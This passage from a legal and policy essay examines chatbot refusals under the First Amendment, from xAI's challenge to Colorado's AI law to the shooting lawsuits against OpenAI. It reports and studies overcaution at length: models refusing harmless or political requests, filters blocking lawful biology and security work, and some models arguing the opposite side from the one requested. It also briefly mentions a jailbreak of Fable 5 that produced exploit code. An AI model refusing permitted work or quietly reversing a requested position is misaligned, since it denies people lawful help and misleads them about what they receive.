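Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately to distinguish cases by how much a human choice determines what a platform removes or shows. In her view, if staff decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if software does nearly all the deleting. It might not protect an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. A human choice is hardest to find when an AI tool determines which posts are "hateful", the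 example that the *Garcia* court relied on.

Barthold considers any such search for human choice unworkable, because no one can say how much is enough. The line is blurry, but some cases are clear. Anthropic's staff wrote the rules that its biology classifier applied to millions of conversations, so the blocks resemble the removal of posts about the candidate. By contrast, nobody at the company planned what its model would write about Juliet's death.

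A developer may therefore have a stronger editorial claim to its refusals than to most of its answers. That makes the editorial argument a rather weak defence against a mandated refusal, which usually blocks answers the developer never considered. The argument is stronger when the developer deliberately decided to answer, as Anthropic did in August when it chose to let textbook virology questions through. A statute that forced Anthropic to block those questions would overrule that decision.

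### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact that disfavours a group. Developers also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk, but the law didn't require refusals. The state could seek $20,000 per violation.

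The definition excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that, with this exclusion, Colorado was choosing between good and bad discrimination and forcing the company to build that choice into Grok. The company says that to comply, it would have to reweight its training data, add guardrails or change what Grok includes in its answers. One technique in the research literature pairs each training sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" with one about a woman. xAI also claims that users would lose candid answers they have a right to receive.

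The exemption is the best part of this argument, because a state that favours one side of a dispute about fairness can be accused of viewpoint discrimination. The claim that the law dictated Grok's opinions is weaker, because the law would have covered a conversation about the history of racial discrimination only if someone used the output as a basis for one of the listed decisions. Even Barthold accepts that a state may ban the use of a model for racially discriminatory hiring, though not that it may decide what goes into the model.

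But the law was worded broadly, covering *any* content that someone used as a basis for a decision. xAI gives the example of a judge who has Grok put job applicants' names, law schools and grades into a spreadsheet. A developer worried about such uses might have made its model refuse to handle job applications at all, although the law did not mention refusal.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, 2026. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But the department based its own case on equal protection, arguing that the law pushed companies to take race and sex into account, so its intervention doesn't show that the federal government regards training as speech.

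Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly requested the suspension. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* noted that Weiser had earlier called the law "really problematic". The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, mentions saving costs and the court's time but doesn't discuss the First Amendment, so a Washington Legal Foundation commentary overstates its significance by counting it as the federal task force's first legal victory.

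Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The lawsuit is still pending because the April order also covers replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. Any violations are protected from enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on that request. The rules were still in draft when the state held a hearing on October 26, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

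No court has yet decided whether a duty to retrain a model compels speech, and xAI's case may not settle the question. A draft from the governor's working group dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. To the extent the new law follows that draft, xAI's main speech claim no longer applies, and the dispute would shift to disclosure.

### When the developer's right works against the user

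xAI presents its own rights and its users' rights as allies, and against a state that wants fewer answers they are. They come apart when the company is the one withholding the answer.

If a legislature took the biology student's side and required chatbots to answer any lawful question that a standard textbook covers, the developer could cite *Tornillo*. Florida's reply law also aimed to give the public more information, and it failed because it overrode editors' decisions. Under *Moody*, a state would have trouble forcing chatbots to refuse less, at least where the refusals follow standards that people at the company chose. The student also has no constitutional claim against the developer, because it is a private company.

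When a user demands a partisan or one-word answer to a subjective political question, Grok "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" under its published system prompt. xAI cites this line as proof of its editorial judgement. For a user who wanted the one-word answer, ignoring the restriction is a refusal, and the stronger xAI's argument is, the less a legislature can do to prevent such refusals.

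Users might therefore do better with a narrower theory, that a mandated refusal is invalid because it keeps information from them. A ruling on that ground gives developers no new right to withhold information, whereas a ruling based on the developer's editorial freedom will also protect companies that block virology questions for their own convenience. Developers' lawyers have good reason to plead both theories, and a judge could accept either.

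A legislature could still help users without overriding the developer's choices by requiring each refusal notice to state whether the block follows from a law or from company policy. The notice would disclose a fact about the product, not an opinion about whether the block is wise. Such a rule would probably survive under the more lenient disclosure cases, though a company might object that it often blocks for both reasons.

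## How much lawful use do refusals block?

The case against mandated refusals depends heavily on how much lawful use they block. Even an accurate filter can block many lawful requests because forbidden ones are rare.

Suppose people send a chatbot 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is for something the law forbids. That makes 1,000 forbidden requests and 9,999,000 lawful ones. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest will stop 990 forbidden requests and 49,995 lawful ones. About 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are therefore lawful.

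In general, let π be the share of requests that are forbidden, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of lawful requests that it wrongly blocks. Then:

lawful share of refusals = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + cπ]

The table varies π and *f* while keeping 10 million requests and a 99 per cent catch rate.

| Forbidden requests | Lawful requests wrongly blocked | Forbidden requests stopped | Lawful requests stopped | Lawful share of refusals |
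|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 990 | 49,995 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 990 | 499,950 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 990 | about 5,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 99,000 | 49,500 | 33% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | about 10 | about 50,000 | 99.98% |

Even with a tenth of the error rate, the filter would refuse five lawful requests for every forbidden one. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could wrongly block only about 1 lawful request in 10,000. A much larger share of its refusals would be correct on a service that attracts wrongdoers, where forbidden requests are common.

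Critics of mandated refusals can quote the 98 per cent, and defenders can reply that 99.5 per cent of lawful requests still get an answer. Both figures are correct, but mistaken refusals aren't spread evenly across topics. Hardly anyone who asks for a pasta recipe gets a refusal. If all 49,995 mistaken refusals fell on 100,000 lawful questions about infectious disease, a biology student who asks how flu spreads would have only an even chance of getting an answer.

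### What Anthropic reports about its filters

Anthropic has published error rates for its "constitutional classifiers", which guard against prompts designed to trick a model. An early version refused 0.38 per cent of requests from real users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by the company's researchers, reports 0.05 per cent for a newer version. Anthropic says the newer version screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little computing power, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

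At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a system that receives 10 million requests refuses 5,000. If 1,000 of the requests were forbidden and the system refused all of them, the other 4,000 refusals, or 80 per cent, would block lawful requests. At a rate of 0.38 per cent, the system would refuse 37,000 lawful requests.

The filters on Claude Fable 5 were much broader. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a news report, cites early Anthropic data showing that over 95 per cent of sessions never switched to a weaker model, which means that nearly 1 in 20 could have switched. The reporter triggered the switch with basic questions about cancer. The session figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of a block, a 5 per cent rate per session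 would mean about 0.26 per cent per request.

Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block a great deal of lawful use. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits help with things like ransomware. It also expects to block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. It allows many lower-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Only the fourth group, which includes debugging and installing security patches, is work the filters aren't meant to block. A penetration tester with a signed contract may therefore be refused every time without adding to the false-positive rate, because Anthropic intends to block those requests even though the work is lawful.

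The same is true in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Even after the August update, which cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, Fable 5 sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The 85 per cent is a relative figure, so it could describe a fall from 20 per cent of biology questions to 3 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

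Outsiders have trouble filling in the missing numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. In September 2026, Anthropic's help page said false positives were least common in biology, in attempts to copy the model's abilities, and in the development of advanced AI. That implies a higher rate in cybersecurity but doesn't show how high.

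### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking models harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces this work to XSTest, a 2024 set of 250 handwritten prompts. Tests with XSTest showed that models often react to a single alarming word. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

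*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran both tests, along with two others, on 21 models that anyone can download. Two of those models also classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26 per cent for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70 per cent for Airavata, a model built for India. One Llama model refused to help design a website for debate about freedom of speech. It also treated a user's statement of pride in being Jewish as a request for something discriminatory.

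Models that refused more harmless requests were not safer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03. Airavata still answered 11.70 per cent of harmful prompts unsafely, while a small Qwen model refused only 0.80 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. This could matter in court, because a state that defends a broad refusal rule as the least restrictive means has to explain why a more precise filter wouldn't work. But most of these models were small or old, and a filter for expert virology is much harder to build than one for insults.

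Newer models have little room left to improve on the older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 5,914 benign prompts to six current models and found that these tests were "close to saturated". However, the study counted blocks by the companies' separate classifiers apart from refusals by the models themselves. A chatbot can therefore do very well on these tests while a classifier in front of it blocks ordinary biology questions.

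The October 2026 study of legal work found that small models running on an organisation's own computers refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts included a legal context. Even claims of legal authority increased refusals. A court clerk who explains why a question about a crime is legitimate may therefore be less likely to get an answer. A law that exempts authorised professionals won't help them much if explaining their role makes the model more likely to refuse.

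### Contested political topics

The tests above mostly concern questions that sound dangerous. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, instead looked at controversial opinions, which the First Amendment protects more clearly. In August and September 2025, it sent 64 lawful prompts to each of eight models. Of these, 24 were requests for the arguments behind a position, for example that transgender athletes should or shouldn't compete in women's tournaments, and 40 were requests for a Facebook post promoting a position.

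| Model | Arguments answered | Facebook posts written | All prompts | February 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
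| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

On average, the models refused about 17 per cent of the prompts. The Western models explained every position, but all except Grok were less willing to advocate one. If a user's own speech has the strongest claim to protection, the Facebook posts matter more than the explanations, because the user wants to publish them.

Refusals have been falling. FIRE reports that refusal rates in earlier rounds of the same project were above 40 per cent in 2024 and about 25 per cent in 2025. The prompts and models changed between rounds, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The researchers also chose the topics themselves and sent each prompt only once, in English. With 64 prompts, the gap between Gemini's 91 per cent and Llama's 95 per cent is about three answers.

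A companion study, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025), drew its questions automatically from news headlines and found no outright refusals. But the models didn't always argue the side they were asked to. When asked for posts answering "no" to a question, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued for "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When asked for "yes", they argued for "no" in 11 and 13 per cent of cases respectively.

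The studies disagree partly because The Future of Free Speech counts a reply that contradicts the request as a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro count it separately. A post that argues the wrong side may be worse for the user than a refusal, because they might publish it without noticing.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

Counting refusals can also exaggerate the loss, because many users still get something useful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale: a direct answer, a partial answer, a plain refusal, a refusal that dwells on policy, and a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial answer when a full one would be dangerous. The student who asks about flu probably loses nothing if the model leaves out only laboratory details.

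Caution can make an answer worse even when the model doesn't refuse. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (*Is Safer Better?*, 2024) had a small Mistral model write replies to posts from a white supremacist forum, with and without an instruction to avoid harmful content. Replies written with the instruction had weaker supporting arguments, and those written without it didn't seem less safe. The model is old, but the experiment identifies a loss of quality that a count of refusals would miss.

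Another alternative is to route blocked requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 initially sent such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and now sends biology questions to Opus 5. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they can reword the question. In the example with 49,995 wrongful blocks, if the weaker model answered 90 per cent of those requests well, only about 5,000 people would leave without a good answer.

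Routing works best when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability, so it is less useful under a law that forbids the output itself. Minnesota's penalty for a nudified picture would be the same whether a strong or a weak model made it, so a company would have to block such pictures on both. Undisclosed routing would be as hard for users to notice as Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research was. When Anthropic made that limit visible, it told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

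A developer can also remove dangerous knowledge from the data before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dual-use biology. This approach suits models that people can download, because they can run them without the developer's filters. But it affects every user, including scientists who work on vaccines. Users get no notice when the missing data makes an answer worse, so an audit of refusals would not detect the problem. Auditors would have to compare how well models trained with and without the data help with lawful biology.

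### Can a filter be perfect?

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of mistake, but for some rules it cannot eliminate both. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this by treating a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a perfect guard as a program that blocks every output in that set and no others. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a given output breaks it.

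The first half of the proof is that any algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. The second half shows that a perfect guard can be used to build such an algorithm. Given any string, a program can search the possible prompts until it finds one that makes the model produce that string, then run the guard on that prompt. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

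A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because an algorithm can check any output against the list. A ban on code that would eventually delete someone's files is undecidable, so no guard, meaning an algorithm that screens outputs, can enforce it perfectly. If a line that deletes the files is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program breaks the rule only if the harmless part finishes. A perfect guard could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, so one that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

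The theorem doesn't show that real filters make many mistakes. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strange programs that nobody will ever request and still make less than one mistake in a billion real conversations. The theorem sets no positive lower bound on the average error, as Amer and colleagues point out, so it doesn't support the 0.5 per cent in the earlier example or any other rate. It also doesn't rule out a perfect guard for a model whose answers have a maximum length. The forbidden answers are then finite in number, so a table could list them in principle, although it would be impossibly large in practice.

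Critics therefore can't use the theorem to show that a law will silence many people, but it does bear on how the law should be written. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of an output specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it covers and the kind of attacker it assumes. For example, a statute might require a filter to stop 99 per cent of a set of test attacks while blocking no more than 0.1 per cent of a sample of ordinary biology questions. A developer could check before release that its filter met both limits, whereas it couldn't confirm in advance that it would comply with a law that penalises every failure.

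Some rules are easier to enforce on actions than on text. When an AI agent runs code on someone's computer, a monitor that tracks everything the code does can stop it when it tries to delete a file, without having to predict whether it will. This doesn't work for a written answer, because any harmful action happens after a person has read it.

### Does the law increase refusals?

Most refusals that researchers have measured appear to be voluntary. No American statute required GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 to decline requests for Facebook posts on lawful political topics. The five American models in that audit answered between 73 and 100 per cent of the prompts under the same federal law, so company policy probably explains most of the difference between them. El Touny, who suspects that fear of liability leads to refusals, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the Gaza reports that Copilot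 had blocked. Liability may still have made all of these companies more cautious, or worried some more than others, but neither comparison can show whether it did.

The Chinese models provide better evidence of a legal effect. Only Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models refused any of the requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Although China sets quotas for refusals, DeepSeek answered 80 per cent of all the prompts, the same share as GPT-5. The law may have had more effect on which subjects DeepSeek refused than on how often it refused.

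The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for a similar pattern across borders in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish such criticism, while the other five, including Britain and Chile, don't. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent about the second. When asked for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although the researchers were in Australia.

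That is a large difference, but the board doesn't attribute it to any one cause. A model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable evidence. Taiwan's results complicate the legal explanation, because Taiwan permits criticism of its leaders but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Models may have absorbed political caution from their training text. PBS reported that the board also suggested companies might have weighed their legal risks. PBS also described a separate university study in which American models picked up government influence from training text in other languages. Legal context made almost no difference to requests for content about violence, which the models refused more than 90 per cent of the time for both groups. Company policy probably matters more for those requests.

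The most direct American evidence comes from June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's launch, the US government prohibited access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it had to disable the model for all customers to ensure compliance. Americans, whom the order didn't cover, lost access until July 1. The practical way to comply went far beyond what the law required, as it did for the Pennsylvania internet providers that blocked more than a million innocent websites.

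While the order was in force, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is rare evidence of a developer increasing wrongful blocks under government pressure. But Anthropic doesn't report how often these blocks occur, and it might have fixed the flaw without an order. The security benefit is also uncertain, because every other model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

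xAI's reported rise in blocked image edits after Minnesota's ban points in the same direction, but nobody has published a breakdown of how many of those edits were lawful.

### How to measure the effect of a law

A convincing study would have to start before a law takes effect. Several states' companion chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so researchers could prepare a fixed set of lawful requests now, such as help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a nurse's question about the warning signs of suicide. They would send these requests to the same chatbots from a state with a new law and from a state without one, before and after the law's start date. Where a law protects only minors, some test accounts would have to give an age under 18.

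Suppose refusals rise from 5 to 9 per cent in the state with the law, and from 5 to 6 per cent in the other state over the same period. Of the first state's increase of 4 percentage points, 1 point probably reflects changes the company made everywhere, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 3 points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of that size would take about 2,000 separate requests in each state at each date, far more than the 64 prompts per model in the 2025 audit.

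If a company changes its chatbot nationwide to comply with one state's law, this design would estimate an effect of zero, because refusals would rise equally in both states. Calvet-Bademunt warns in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, which would create the same problem for international comparisons. Researchers could add chatbots that the law doesn't cover as a comparison, but those may differ in other ways.

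A developer could get a clearer answer from its own records. It could run the same sample of real requests through the filter it used before the law and the one it built to comply, without showing users the results. Independent reviewers would then label the requests on which the two filters disagreed. If the new filter stopped 30 more forbidden requests and 3,000 more lawful ones, a court could weigh the harmful use prevented against the lawful use blocked. The company's internal documents could show whether it made the change because of the law. From July 2027, chatbot operators in California will have to report their crisis referrals under SB 243, and the state could ask for this comparison in the same report.

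## When may the law forbid dangerous instructions?

A user loses no protected speech when a chatbot refuses to give an answer that a state could punish a person for giving. American law does not generally ban dangerous information, and anyone can buy a chemistry textbook or a guide to picking locks. But a state can sometimes punish a person for sharing such information, usually because of what that person knew or intended.

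### Why the incitement test fits badly

Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he spoke at a rally about possible revenge against the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The test is hard to meet. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he wasn't calling for imminent action.

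Instructions rarely meet either condition. A recipe for an explosive doesn't urge anyone to use it, and a reader may wait months before doing so. If *Brandenburg* applied to all speech about crime, it would protect a man who tells a burglar how to disable the alarm at a bank the burglar plans to rob next month. Courts have long treated that man as an accomplice. The difficult question is when giving instructions becomes helping with a crime.

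### The hit-man manual

Lawrence Horn wanted the money that his disabled eight-year-old son had received in a medical settlement. He hired James Perry, who killed the boy, the boy's mother and a nurse at the family's home in Maryland in March 1993. More than a year earlier, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin, a mail-order publisher, and he followed many of its directions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

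The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for Paladin. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help with murder.

Hoping to win on the law alone, Paladin made the relatives' case unusually easy by formally conceding that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out contract killings, and that it had assisted Perry. The court thought a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book's text and marketing. But it also suggested that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a publisher merely foresees, or even knows, that readers could misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it had actually intended to help criminals.

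An AI developer whose policies forbid violent uses is unlikely to make a similar concession. *Rice* is a greater threat to a company that removes a model's safeguards and advertises the model to criminals.

In an earlier case, *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the court did not require intent. It upheld a negligence verdict against a magazine over a murder arranged through its "gun for hire" advertisement, because the ad's wording revealed a clear danger to the public. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for the free speech group FIRE, notes that both decisions are controversial among First Amendment advocates.

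### Teaching someone to make a bomb

Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 1999, makes it a crime under certain conditions to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, or to distribute information on the subject. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors can prove the offence by showing that the defendant *intended* someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, which could cover information posted on a public web page. They can also prove it by showing that the defendant gave the information to a particular person *knowing* that this person intended such a crime.

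A chemistry lecturer who explains why some compounds are unstable commits no offence, even if a student later builds a bomb. But the lecturer commits an offence by privately teaching bomb-making to a student who has announced a plan to attack a courthouse.

A law that made chatbots refuse under the same conditions would deny lawful users almost nothing. But it might also prevent little harm, because an attacker could get an answer by not mentioning the attack.

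### The hydrogen bomb and the Kurdish rebels

The government has occasionally tried to suppress dangerous information no matter who wanted it. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act forbade people to communicate secret weapons data if they had reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

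In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help another country get the bomb sooner. He considered wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish a lesser harm than wrongly allowing publication, which he feared could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

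About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. His preliminary order doesn't bind other courts, although a state that wanted to suppress weapons knowledge for everyone would probably cite it.

Morland's article alarmed the government because it combined scattered facts, as a language model can. Warren found that the article included ideas that weren't publicly available. A state defending a mandated refusal would similarly have to show that the model adds something to what people can already find.

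In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the recipient's identity mattered more than the information. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a foreign terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal law forbids giving listed groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny but upheld the ban by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that even harmless help could free a group's resources for violence and make it seem more legitimate.

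Under that law, the speaker must know that the group is listed or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to further its violence. The ruling covers only help given to such a group or coordinated with it. Independent advocacy remains legal, and the Court did not decide whether Congress could ban similar help to domestic groups. *Humanitarian Law Project* would therefore support a law requiring developers to cut off users they know are acting for a listed group, even users who only want help drafting a petition to the United Nations. It offers little support for requiring developers to refuse everyone else the same help.

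### Volokh on crime-facilitating speech

Outside these situations the law is unclear. Volokh calls it "a difficult and unresolved question" whether the Constitution protects accurate information that some readers will use to commit crimes. He thinks an AI company's risk depends on the state of mind a law requires. If the law punishes only purposeful help, the company is not liable unless the employees responsible for the software intended to promote crime. Courts might allow liability for knowingly distributing such information, but they are unlikely to allow it for negligence, because they have been sceptical of such claims when a third party does the physical harm.

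In a 2005 law review article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh proposed that the state should be able to punish speech that facilitates crime in three situations: when the speaker gives the information to a few people, knowing they will probably use it to commit a crime; when the information has virtually no lawful use; and when it could contribute to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

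The exception for extraordinary harm, which the Supreme Court has not adopted, matters most for AI because it doesn't depend on what the speaker knows about the recipient. A state could use it to defend a rule against explaining how to build a biological weapon, even to a user who has given no sign of bad intent.

### What could count as knowledge?

Section 842(p) and *Rice* assume that a person decided to help someone. When a chatbot answers a question, usually no employee has read the question, and a court can't convict the model. For these rules to apply to AI, something else has to replace the speaker's knowledge.

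A developer's general awareness that some users are criminals is a poor substitute for specific knowledge, much like a bookseller's guess that something in his stock is obscene. Tone compares generic bomb-making instructions with a guide written for terrorists on how to blow up a particular building in Washington. The guide's publisher can easily foresee the attack, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, even if a user could get the same information from the model.

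Repeated warnings about a specific flaw make the harm easier to foresee. Tone accepts that such warnings would strengthen a negligence claim, but argues that they don't prove the developer intended harm or owed the victim a duty of care. This seems too generous to a developer that ignored detailed reports of a flaw. The law doesn't always require intent, since knowledge of another person's plans can satisfy section 842(p). But the reports would have to show more than the model's ability to discuss explosives. They might show, for example, that the model kept helping users who had announced an attack.

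A user's stated purpose is the closest equivalent to what a human helper would know. Tone describes a stranger who hears that someone plans to rob a specific bank, coaches them through the robbery and suggests where to hide the money. The First Amendment doesn't protect that stranger. If a user types the same plan into a chatbot and gets the same coaching, the conversation contains all the facts that would make a human helper guilty.

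The developer can object that nobody at the company read the conversation. A legislature could answer by requiring companies to build systems that respond to explicit statements of violent intent, and penalising companies that recklessly fail to do so. The company's fault would then lie in how its employees built and tested the system, which a court can examine without deciding what the model "knew". The rule would not apply to the biology student's question about flu, because the student hasn't stated a plan to hurt anyone.

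A stated purpose may be a lie, as when a bomber claims to be a novelist, or it may belong to a character, as when a novelist writes a bomber's lines in the first person. The law already deals with this problem for human helpers, because a librarian who honestly believes that a reader is writing a thriller doesn't *know* that the reader is planning a murder. A developer needs the same protection, or it will refuse to help with crime fiction.

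Suspicious patterns are harder to handle than explicit statements. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people who ask when a building is busiest plans to attack it, and that questions about news coverage of shootings are 1,000 times as common among these attackers as among everyone else. A user who asks both questions then has about a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. The combination is alarming, but a chatbot that refused everyone who asked both would turn away about 99 innocent people for each attacker. If the user also showed a warning sign 100 times as common among attackers, the chance would rise to about 50 per cent. A human helper who recognised those odds and gave tactical advice anyway might well be reckless.

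### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and violence

These figures are invented, but the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, raise a similar problem. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, is suing OpenAI for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). She alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* notes that Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder.

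Reason argues that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that didn't obviously reveal a murderous purpose. If that is right, the case is very different from both *Rice* and section 842(p). Students, for example, also ask about busy times when they want a table at lunch. The widow's best response would be to show that the conversation as a whole revealed a plan, even if no single question did.

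Her suit also alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm. Unlike a refusal, an alert wouldn't withhold an answer. But if each reported user had a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, a company would on average report 99 innocent people for each attacker, and some users would stop asking sensitive questions.

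OpenAI has argued in response to a suit over the shooting that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. It has also claimed First Amendment protection for ChatGPT's output, Columbia Journalism Review reports. The widow's argument that free speech doesn't shield the company's conduct may help her claim over the missing alert system. It helps less with any claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer, because the alleged harm would then come from what the answer told the gunman. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

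Another group of cases concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The legal action has grown to 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

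Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI denies having the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

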